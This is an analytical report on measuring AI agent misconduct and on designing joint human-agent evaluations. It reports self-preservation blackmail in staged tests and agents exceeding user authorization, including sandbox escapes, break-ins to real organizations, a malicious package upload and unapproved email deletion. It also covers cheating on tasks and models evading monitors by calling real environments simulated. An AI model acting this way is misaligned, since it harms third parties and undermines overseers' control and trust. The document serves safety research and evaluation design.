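### Blackmail at an invented company

The best-known tests of this kind are the *Agentic Misalignment* scenarios, which Anthropic published in 2025. Sixteen models from several developers played an email agent that could read all the mail at a fictional company and send messages without human approval. In one scenario, the agent learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%, while Llama 4 Maverick never did with the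 same prompt.

Anthropic designed the scenario to produce blackmail. It reworked the prompts until its own models misbehaved more often, and it closed off milder options by specifying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody could reach the chief executive. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. Anthropic also said it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments, by its own models or anyone else's.

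A 96% rate in the test is compatible with no known cases in use, because the test measures only what an agent does once it is in that situation:

$$\text{rate in use} = s \times m$$

Here *s* is the share of jobs in which the situation arises, and *m* is the share of those in which the agent misbehaves. If the situation arose in one job in ten million (an invented figure), an *m* of 96% would mean about one blackmail attempt in ten million jobs. Researchers can estimate *m* from tests, but they need records of use to estimate *s*.

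Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Its 2026 follow-up describes other failures in simulated work, such as altering records and hiding a code change. Developers can train away a failure they know about, so a low rate of misconduct on an old, well-known test may be weak evidence of how a model will behave on the next test.

### Current test rates

Newer tests use more ordinary situations. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding what their users had authorized and built 286 tasks from them. In one task, a user asks for help with a compilation error, and the agent may consult a developer forum but may not post there from the user's account. They tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three scaffolds, for a total of 6,864 runs.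 Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the combinations of model, effort and scaffold.

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed what she authorized in one of them. That is true only if her tasks resemble theirs, each of which contains some pressure to overstep. But their figure may also understate the risk, because they counted only the oversteps they had specified in advance and limited each run to five minutes, while a longer job gives an agent more chances to go wrong. The pressures were also fairly realistic. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request, than under planted malicious instructions (23.5% against 17.6%).

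The agents could contact a simulated user, who answered questions and refused anything out of bounds but didn't monitor the agents. Agents that asked before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may not have caused the difference, because a cautious agent might both ask more and overstep less. If asking did cause it, and every agent asked, the overall rate would fall from 19.2% to about 14%, so a person who only answers questions would prevent about a quarter of the oversteps.

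Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, and none of their four models averaged above 23.7%. The two tests define misconduct differently, though both include crossing a boundary the agent shouldn't. A gap that large for one model means that neither figure is simply its rate of misconduct. Differences between models on the same test are more informative, and they are big enough here that an estimate for agents in general would be of little use to someone choosing between these two models.

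Even within a test, evaluators count only the cheating they detect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses a model to look for cheating in its evaluations and treats the results as lower bounds because the model may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise warns that its figures show what its tool detected, not an absolute rate.

Monitoring sometimes finds a much lower rate of misconduct than testing does. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model behaved destructively 18 to 25% of the time in a stress test, while Anthropic's offline monitoring found it getting around restrictions in under 0.01% of completions. These figures cover different behaviours and use different units. A completion is a single response, and a long job may take a hundred of them. If each completion had an independent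 0.01% chance of getting around restrictions, this would happen in about 1% of such jobs. That is still far below the stress-test rate, as we would expect if most work never puts the agent under that kind of pressure.

### Tests that reached real organizations

An autonomous evaluation can cause harm. In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, the models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. After OpenAI disclosed this in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organizations in six of 141,006 runs.

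The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent must break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. The prompt told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection most programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed and ran it within about an hour, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. In four other runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.

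According to Anthropic's September follow-up, no human took part in these runs, which involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. The earliest incident in the July report dated from April, so it took about three months to come to light. The two organizations Anthropic had contacted by then hadn't noticed anything. The first search missed a January incident, which the company found only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

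The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for its own hacking tests. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute itself reported the behaviour.

In the tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that customers get. When Anthropic replayed its three main incidents through Claude Code's automated reviewer, the reviewer blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of those by an internal research model. Anthropic judged that the reviewer would have stopped two of the three incidents. It also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

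That is reasonable for the hacking itself, but the recklessness behind it also appeared outside hacking tests. In simulated software and data engineering tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get past its sandbox boundary in about 60% of runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Evaluators now have to supervise their own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting web access makes the tests safer but less like actual use, where agents can often use the whole internet.

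### Whether the agent treats the situation as real

A model might behave differently if it recognizes a test. In 2025, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before acting in the blackmail scenario. It blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was in an evaluation. Based on these figures, tests would understate misconduct in use.

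In 2026, Anthropic built a simulation of the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in it about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so it's hard to know what they would have done on the real internet.

A model's statements are also poor evidence of what it would do. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated during the real incident that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on faulty test environments, but by September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue the task. Whether a test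 result should be adjusted up or down to estimate misconduct in use seems to depend on the model and the scenario.

### Misconduct in ordinary tasks

Some of the recorded cases occurred outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic identified the cases itself and judged their real-world impact to be minimal.

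*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, says the cases described in detail arose in work such as web searches, scientific analysis and form filling. In most of them, the agent couldn't finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of them, but notes that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. The report combines evaluations, which normally run unattended, with internal use, where an employee may have been following the work.

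A person was supervising the agent in the inbox deletion mentioned earlier. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) identifies her as Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it to wait for her approval. The same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent apparently lost the instruction when it compressed the mail to fit its working memory. She noticed while it was still deleting emails, but couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The agent's good record in testing did not predict its misconduct in use, and the difference was probably just the amount of mail.

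By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that one of the company's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, but the Australian government didn't hear about the breach until September, so for about three months it couldn't check the effects for itself.

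### The missing denominator

It is tempting to turn such a list into a rate, but the number of published cases depends on three unknowns:

$$\text{published cases} = N \times p \times d$$

Here *N* is the number of jobs, *p* is now the chance of misconduct in a job, and *d* is the chance that someone notices and publishes it. Suppose OpenAI's 19 cases came from ten million jobs (an invented number). If half of all misconduct is noticed and published, *p* is about four in a million. If only one case in a thousand is, *p* is about two in a thousand, or 500 times higher.

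There is good reason to think *d* is often small. The organizations that Anthropic contacted had missed the break-ins, and Anthropic's first search missed one of its own incidents. One of its offline monitors would probably have missed the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Misconduct with a plausible excuse is therefore especially likely to go uncounted.

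The number of known cases also rises when people look harder. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so a cluster of reports in one summer doesn't show that agents got worse that summer.

The number of runs isn't enough to estimate how often misconduct will recur if most runs offered no opportunity for it. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while the UK AI Security Institute's nine in 43 is about one in five. Different models and tasks explain some of that gap, but most of Anthropic's evaluation environments also have no internet connection, while the institute had switched it on. Anthropic's figures for flagged sessions, discussed earlier, have a related limitation.

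Companies could supply some of the missing numbers. US congressman Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorized container, and complained that the company's reply of 24 August 2026 didn't address the question. An answer would be most useful with the total number of jobs and a description of how the company had searched for cases. Without those, a company that searched carefully could look worse than a careless one because it found more cases.

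### What the cases establish

The recorded cases show that agents sometimes exceed their authority outside staged scenarios, including on routine work. They support the findings from tests of overreach more than those from the blackmail scenarios. Anthropic found no sign in its cybersecurity incidents that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. However, the recorded cases resemble the tests by Zhang and colleagues partly because those tests were based on real cases.

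They also show that misconduct in use can be worse than test results suggest. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. Its later simulations easily reproduced the behaviour, but by then the researchers knew what to look for. Anthropic says that building tests that represent deployment is an open problem.

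People noticed misconduct much sooner when they were supervising. Yue saw the deletions as they happened, while break-ins by unattended agents went unnoticed for months. Comparing so few cases is risky, especially since supervisors who refuse a bad command in time rarely have an incident to publish. But within months, stolen credentials can spread or backups can expire, so risk estimates for unattended agents shouldn't assume that people will undo the damage.

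A single case can show how far the damage from misconduct might reach, though not how often misconduct happens. One package that stayed online for about an hour ran on fifteen systems whose owners had no connection with the test. The Decoder reports that every frontier model the UK AI Security Institute tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations, and that the institute expects the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate of cheating stays the same.

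## How to evaluate a person and an agent together

Each of the studies so far measured one part of supervised use, such as how many dangerous commands people stop or how often they rescue a stalled agent. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025) argue for testing the whole arrangement, by having a person and an AI system solve a task jointly. They call such a test a centaur evaluation. (In chess, a centaur is a person who plays with a computer's help.)

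Haupt and Brynjolfsson, like Kulveit and colleagues, worry that testing AI alone steers developers towards replacing people. Joint tests would avoid this and can measure helpfulness and interpretability directly, because someone has to use the output. They add that joint tests can be harder and more realistic than existing tests.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a web page about the project, expresses the idea as a formula:

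$$Y = f(K, L)$$

The team's performance is *Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*), where *K* is the computing budget the AI can use and *L* is the minutes of human time. An autonomous evaluation measures only *f*(*K*, 0). Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of its tasks with no help, 68% with ten minutes of a person's time and 71% with thirty (invented numbers). Each of the first ten minutes then adds 0.8 percentage points, and each of the next twenty adds 0.15. In the espionage campaign described earlier, operators needed only minutes to review hours of the agent's work, so the first few minutes may also be the most important for misuse.

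Haupt and Brynjolfsson want teams of people and agents to score well. Someone estimating risk may hope for a low score if the task is an attack. If the task is ordinary work, the evaluator has to count the damage done during the work as well as the score.

### What makes joint tests hard to run

An evaluator can run an agent alone a thousand times over a weekend, but testing it with people means recruiting, training and paying them. The Stanford page acknowledges this and adds that many machine-learning teams have little experience designing experiments. The Stanford group's own joint evaluations were still in preparation. A large developer can afford such a study, though. Paying 300 engineers $100 an hour for two hours would cost $60,000.

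People also vary much more than copies of a model do. In the experiment on silent defects, advanced programmers did far better than beginners, so a team's score depends partly on who took part. Risk estimates should reflect that attackers and supervisors vary too. Evaluators can report results for novices and experts separately, but then each group needs enough participants.

Results also go out of date. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that reviewers may ask why a study didn't include some other model, and that answering would mean recruiting a new group of participants. The time horizons METR measures now double about every 3.6 months, so by the end of a study that takes that long, the agent tested has about half the time horizon of its successors.

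Kulveit and colleagues consider the challenges real but surmountable, and no bigger than others the field has overcome. They are probably right about cost. How quickly a result becomes outdated depends on what the study measured. A team's success rate can change with every new model, but whether people notice a dangerous command in a permission prompt depends mostly on their attention and on the screen in front of them. The rate at which people catch such commands may therefore hold for several models, at least until their habits change.

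### Setting up a joint test

1. Choose the comparison groups. The basic set is a person alone, the agent alone, and the two together, all with the same tasks, time limit and scoring. The evaluator assigns people to groups at random, or has each person work under several conditions on different tasks in random order.
2. Fix what the person may do. The evaluator decides at which of the six points in the database example a participant can step in, how long she has, and what she knows that the agent doesn't.
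3. Plant errors. At a random point, the test system inserts an action that the evaluator already knows to be harmful or wrong. It should fit the agent's real work, so that nobody takes it for a glitch, and it should be rare, so that people don't start looking for it.
4. Record the outcomes, including those that a success rate leaves out.

Six measures cover most of what a risk estimate needs:

- Success is the share of jobs that meet the required standard.
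- Harm is the share of jobs that end with damage nobody has undone.
- The catch rate comes from the planted actions. The evaluator should also report how many safe actions the person refuses.
- Human minutes are the time she spends reading, typing and deciding, but not waiting.
- Interventions are the occasions on which she changes the agent's course. It helps to count those that add knowledge separately from those that stop an action.
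- Deference is how much more often she picks an option when the agent favours it, which Anthropic measured in its trial with analysts.

### Complementarity in a stock-ordering game

To find out whether a team beats both of its members, researchers subtract the better solo score from the team's score:

$$\text{complementarity} = Y_{\text{team}} - \max(Y_{\text{person}},\ Y_{\text{agent}})$$

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, applied this formula to a game in which a player repeatedly decides how many units of a product to order. Unsold stock costs money to hold, and a customer who finds an empty shelf is a lost sale. Orders take time to arrive, and some never do. In a classroom experiment, 69 volunteers played up to three games based on real demand data, with a different form of assistance in each. The scores are profits on a standardized scale:

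| Who decided | Score |
|---|---|
| A standard ordering algorithm | 0.376 |
| A person who saw the algorithm's recommendation | 0.466 |
| An AI that saw the algorithm's recommendation | 0.482 |
| A person who saw the AI's recommendation and reasoning | 0.534 |
| An AI that received a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

Baek and colleagues took the better of the two solo scores in each game. These scores averaged 0.4842 and the team averaged 0.5338, so complementarity was 0.0496, a gain of about 10% that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The "person alone" still had the algorithm, as stock managers often do, so the experiment shows what AI adds to an existing tool. People were especially useful when an order had gone missing, because the algorithm kept counting it as on its way and the AI sometimes failed to correct this.

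The gain disappeared when the AI made the decisions and people only gave it guidance every four periods. This arrangement, which is closer to how experienced users supervise coding agents, scored slightly below the AI alone, though the difference could be due to chance. An evaluator who tested only one arrangement could have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

Average complementarity can be positive even if no player does better with the AI than both the player and the AI would do alone. Suppose the AI scores 0.5 alone, half of the players would score 0.4 alone, and the other half would score 0.6. If the weaker players copy the AI and the stronger ones ignore it, the average score is 0.55 and complementarity is 0.05, which is about what the experiment found. But each player in this example has only matched the better of their own solo score and the AI's.

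Nobody played the same game both with and without the AI, so Baek and colleagues couldn't check this person by person. They proved a lower bound instead:

$$P(\text{person gains}) \ge \max_t \big(F_a(t) - F_b(t)\big)$$

Here *F*ₐ(*t*) is the share of people whose better solo score, their own or the AI's, is at most *t*, and *F*ᵦ(*t*) is the share of teams that score at most *t*. If the better solo score is at most *t* for 70% of people, but only 30% of teams score at most *t*, then at least 40% of people must have gained from working with the AI. In the three games, this lower bound was 60.5%, 30.2% and 35.9%, with wide margins of error.

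Some people did gain from working with the AI, but by less than the headline figure of 0.0496. Measured against the better of each person's own score and the AI's, the average gain was 0.048 in one game, 0.022 in another and −0.012 in the third, or about 0.019 overall. People would have gained the other 0.03 or so just by matching the better solo score. This matters for misuse because a skilled attacker who ignores the AI is no more dangerous with it, even if the AI makes the average attacker more dangerous.

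Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out further limits. A team can achieve complementarity and still be bad at the task, for example if it is right 30% of the time and each member alone is right 20% of the time. A team can also do better on average but worse on a group of cases. The gain may also take more human effort than it is worth, so they recommend aiming for "efficient complementarity", which takes that effort into account. A simple measure of this would divide the gain by the human minutes spent.

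The correction to an autonomous evaluation is the team's score minus the agent's score. Complementarity is also the wrong correction, because it is smaller than this difference whenever the person alone does better than the agent alone.

### How benchmarks choose their tasks

In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) gave 45 computer science students and recent graduates four programming tasks each, two to do alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that can work as an agent. People alone passed 18.89% of the tasks (17 of 90), people with the agent passed 31.11% (28 of 90), and the agent alone, running Claude Sonnet 4, passed 0.67% (3 of 450). Complementarity, here the team's gain over people alone, was about 12 percentage points, but testing the agent alone would have understated the team's pass rate by about 30 points.

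The agent scored near zero because Luo and colleagues selected tasks that leading models rarely solved. They kept a type of task only if their main test model solved at most 5% of its versions and every other leading model solved at most 10%. They used vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code to make the tasks hard for agents, and tedious programming to make them slow for people. The gain over people working alone is still a real finding.

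With this selection, the agent's own success rate *q* is close to zero, so the earlier formula for success with a person, *q* + (1 − *q*)*f* − *qs*, reduces to roughly *f*, the share of failures that the person repairs. The result leaves out *s*, the share of successes she spoils. Suppose an agent alone completes 70 of 100 ordinary jobs, and an engineer repairs 10 of its 30 failures but spoils 5 of its 70 successes. Over all 100 jobs, she raises the success rate from 70% to 75%. An evaluator who kept only the 30 failures would report a rise from zero to 33%.

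Luo and colleagues tested models available in July 2025 and note that newer agents may be able to do some of the tasks alone. The benchmark would then need new tasks to stay difficult, and with those tasks it would again show a large benefit from human help.

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varies how much a person takes part in a task, with GPT-4.1 simulating the person. It defines five levels, from full automation to work that the person drives throughout, and mostly tests three of them. The 397 tasks come from six fields, including airline customer service, coding and research. Moving from full automation to equal partnership raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 points across five models, all of them now old. The weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, gained nothing, apparently because it couldn't use the help.

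This benchmark includes tasks the agent can complete alone, so it can detect when adding a person makes the agent fail. With GPT-4.1 also acting as the agent, help from the simulated person let it complete 2 of the 26 airline tasks it had failed alone, but it then failed 4 of the 5 it had completed alone. Some of that may be chance, since there were few tasks and each was run once. On research tasks, successes rose from 4 to 20 out of 30. When the simulated person volunteered information at a fixed point instead of waiting for the agent to ask, the agent had 27 new successes and 13 new failures across coding and research tasks.

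Partnership also raised the safety rate by 27 points on 35 tasks that included actions needing a person's permission. A task counted as safe if the agent never took such an action without approval. The rate therefore measures whether the agent asks for approval. It doesn't measure whether the person would refuse a bad request, and would be the same if they approved every request without reading it.

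*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) presents the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, which tests the agent as a teammate instead of scoring the team. Each of its 240 tasks has three versions. In the first, the model works alone with all the facts. In the second, it works in a team where nothing goes wrong. In the third, one member of the team causes a problem, such as pressing for an unsafe shortcut. That member follows a script, and other models play the rest of the team. The benchmark uses no human participants, partly because they would know that a staged conflict was a test.

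A task counts only if the model solves it alone, the reverse of how CentaurEval selects tasks. This fixes *q* at 100%, so a team cannot improve on the model's solo result. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic kept 96 to 98% of their solo successes in a normal team. When a teammate caused trouble, the best result was 82.2 out of 100, from Gemini 4 Argon with extra reasoning.

Those flagship models resisted unsafe pressure in at least 93% of tests. They passed 97% of jobs they started themselves, but 81% when they took over the same jobs from a weaker model that had cheated or written a false record. They failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the cheat was still in the final code. Switching to a stronger model halfway through a job therefore doesn't guarantee that earlier cheating or false records will be fixed.

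| Test | Who played the person | Which tasks counted | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| CentaurEval | 45 students and graduates | Ones that agents nearly always failed | Successes that people spoil |
| HAS-Bench | GPT-4.1 | A mixture | Whether real people would help as much |
| Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark | A script and other models | Ones that the model solved alone | Failures that teammates repair |

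To estimate the net effect of supervision, an evaluator should choose tasks without regard to whether the agent can do them alone. The evaluator should then report separately how often supervision corrects an agent's failure and how often it turns a success into a failure.

### Whether simulated users behave like people

A simulated user is a model that plays the human's part in a test. Simulated users would remove most of the cost of joint evaluation if they behaved enough like people.

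Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared real and simulated users on τ-bench, where an agent serves a customer. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, then gave the same role to 31 models. They scored similarity to people on an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent. The closest model scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

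The models playing customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, showed little real uncertainty and, when the agent made a mistake, tried something else without objecting. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people.

The simulated customers were closer to people on task outcomes than on style. When tasks were grouped by difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o as the customer differed from its rate with people by about 10 points on average. With GPT-5.1, the difference was about 17 points. The agent's success rates with different groups of people differed by about 8 points.

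Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. Replacing one simulator with another changed success rates by up to 9 points. The participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and the simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American English. Because the error varies with the task, the simulator and the user, an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

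Some simulated users don't even follow their instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated user separately from the agent. In one example, the user volunteers a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes the step the task was supposed to test. The most common failure barely affects the agent's score, so an evaluator who looked only at that score would miss it. A simulated user that passes may still behave quite unlike a person, because the benchmark measures only whether it follows its instructions.

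These studies all concern customers. A simulated supervisor could be much less realistic, since a model in Anthropic's planted-command trial blocked most of the dangerous commands that people approved. A joint test that used a model to approve or reject the agent's actions might therefore overstate the human catch rate several times over. Evaluators could avoid this by first measuring how often people catch harmful actions, then programming the simulated supervisor to catch them at the same rate. They could then run thousands of supervised jobs cheaply, as long as the measured rate still applied.

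The simulated person's interaction style also affects the result. In HAS-Bench, changing only this style moved the success rate by up to 22 points in coding and 63 in bargaining. An evaluator who uses only one simulated personality could therefore get very different results depending on which one they choose, especially in a field like bargaining.

### Lessons from uplift trials

Researchers who run uplift trials have already faced many of the practical problems, and Paskov and colleagues collected their experience. One problem is deciding what the control group may use. Many everyday tools now include AI, so "without AI" is hard to define. It is also hard to enforce, because anyone can open a chatbot, whereas the control group in a drug trial usually can't get the drug.

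Suppose AI raises a success rate from 30% to 50%, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group then scores 35%, the measured effect shrinks from 20 points to 15, and the trial needs nearly twice as many people to detect it. The experts suggested restricted laptops, monitoring, and an amnesty after the study for participants who admit to cheating. But strict rules can lead participants to withhold tasks they don't want to do without AI, as developers in METR's study did.

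The AI system may also change during the study. One expert noticed a model refusing more requests than it used to, apparently after an update, and no longer had access to the older version. In a three-month trial, people who start late might use a different system from those who start early. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available until the study ends.

Participants' skill with AI also affects the results. Someone who has never used AI may gain little from it today but a lot after six months of practice. Researchers can measure experience beforehand, balance it across the groups and give everyone some training.

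People in an uplift trial know whether they have an AI, so their expectations can affect how they work. Researchers can at least hide from graders which group each result came from. In a trial of supervision, by contrast, if everyone gets the agent and only the permission prompts differ, participants don't need to know that there are two versions.

Misuse studies have two further limits. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they rely on students or professionals with different motives. They also can test only some routes to the harm, and finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others. Readers often can't judge these choices, because developers' reports may not make clear basic details such as whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

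One expert suggested a cheaper method that uses the staged releases companies often plan anyway. If the order of release doesn't depend on who the users are, researchers can compare users who have the new version with those still waiting for it. For example, a company planning to replace permission prompts with an automated reviewer could switch a random half of its users first and compare harm between the two halves. Random assignment would keep the comparison from being skewed by cautious users choosing one setting and careless users the other.

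### A design for a coding agent

Suppose a company wants to know how much supervision changes what its coding agent can do, and whether better permission prompts would help engineers stop harmful actions. Its current prompts show only the command, and the new ones add a model-written sentence about what the command will do.

The tasks are database migrations on copies of a fictional company's systems. The evaluator chooses them for variety, without checking which ones the agent can do. Each engineer gets a page of background that isn't in the code, such as the fact that a finance report still uses an old column.

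| Group | Who works | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | The agent, with the written task | 2,000 runs |
| Agent with background | The agent, with the task and the page of background | 2,000 runs |
| Person alone | An engineer without AI | 60 people |
| Ordinary prompts | An engineer and the agent | 120 people |
| New prompts | An engineer and the agent | 120 people |

Each engineer does two one-hour jobs. Those with the agent can approve or refuse its actions, answer its questions, interrupt it and review the result, but they can't turn off the approval prompts. In one of their jobs, chosen at random, the test system alters a command so that it also deletes a column the company needs. If the engineer approves it, the command runs on the copy, and the evaluator records whether she notices and restores the column. The evaluator calculates success rates from the other job, which has no planted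 action, and also counts how many safe commands the engineer refuses.

The number of people depends mainly on the difference in catch rates that the company wants to detect. Ordinary prompts might have a catch rate of about 15%, close to the result of the planted-command trial, and the company would like to know if the new ones double it. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number needed in each group:

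$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.1275 + 0.21)}{0.0225} \approx 118$$

Telling a 15% rate from a 30% rate takes about 120 people per group. The 1.96 in the calculation corresponds to a 5% significance level, which is a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so if the rates really are 15% and 30%, one study in five would miss the difference. Smaller improvements need far more people, about 900 per group to tell 15% from 20%.

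Planting four harmful actions per person instead of one would reduce the number of people needed to about 56 per group, if the four results from each person had a correlation of 0.3. But seeing four harmful commands in two hours might make participants suspicious, which would inflate the measured catch rate.

The two supervised groups also provide 240 jobs without a planted action. Running the agent alone 2,000 times would establish its success rate quite precisely. If that rate is 60%, about 180 supervised jobs are enough to detect a rise to 70%. The company keeps the model version fixed, balances the groups by experience with agents, and writes down its planned analysis before it starts.

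Suppose the success rates are 60% for the agent alone, 66% for the agent with the background, 45% for engineers alone and 70% for engineers with the agent. Complementarity is 10 percentage points, and the autonomous evaluation understated supervised success by the same amount. Six of those points came from information that could be written down, so the company could capture them in future tests by giving the agent the background. The other four depended on having an engineer there.

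Suppose also that the new prompts raise the catch rate from 15% to 30%. If engineers review every action, the expected number of harmful attempts could rise by 43% before the supervised agent did more harm than the unsupervised one. With the ordinary prompts, it could rise by only 18%. The company could use these figures to decide whether supervision justifies giving the agent access to a live database.

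When the next model comes out, the company can repeat the solo runs within days and keep using the old catch rate for a while, but it should retest people if the new agent presents its actions differently. To track engineers' attention over time, the company could plant a harmless imitation of a dangerous command in volunteers' real work once a month and see whether the volunteers stop fewer of these commands as the year goes on.
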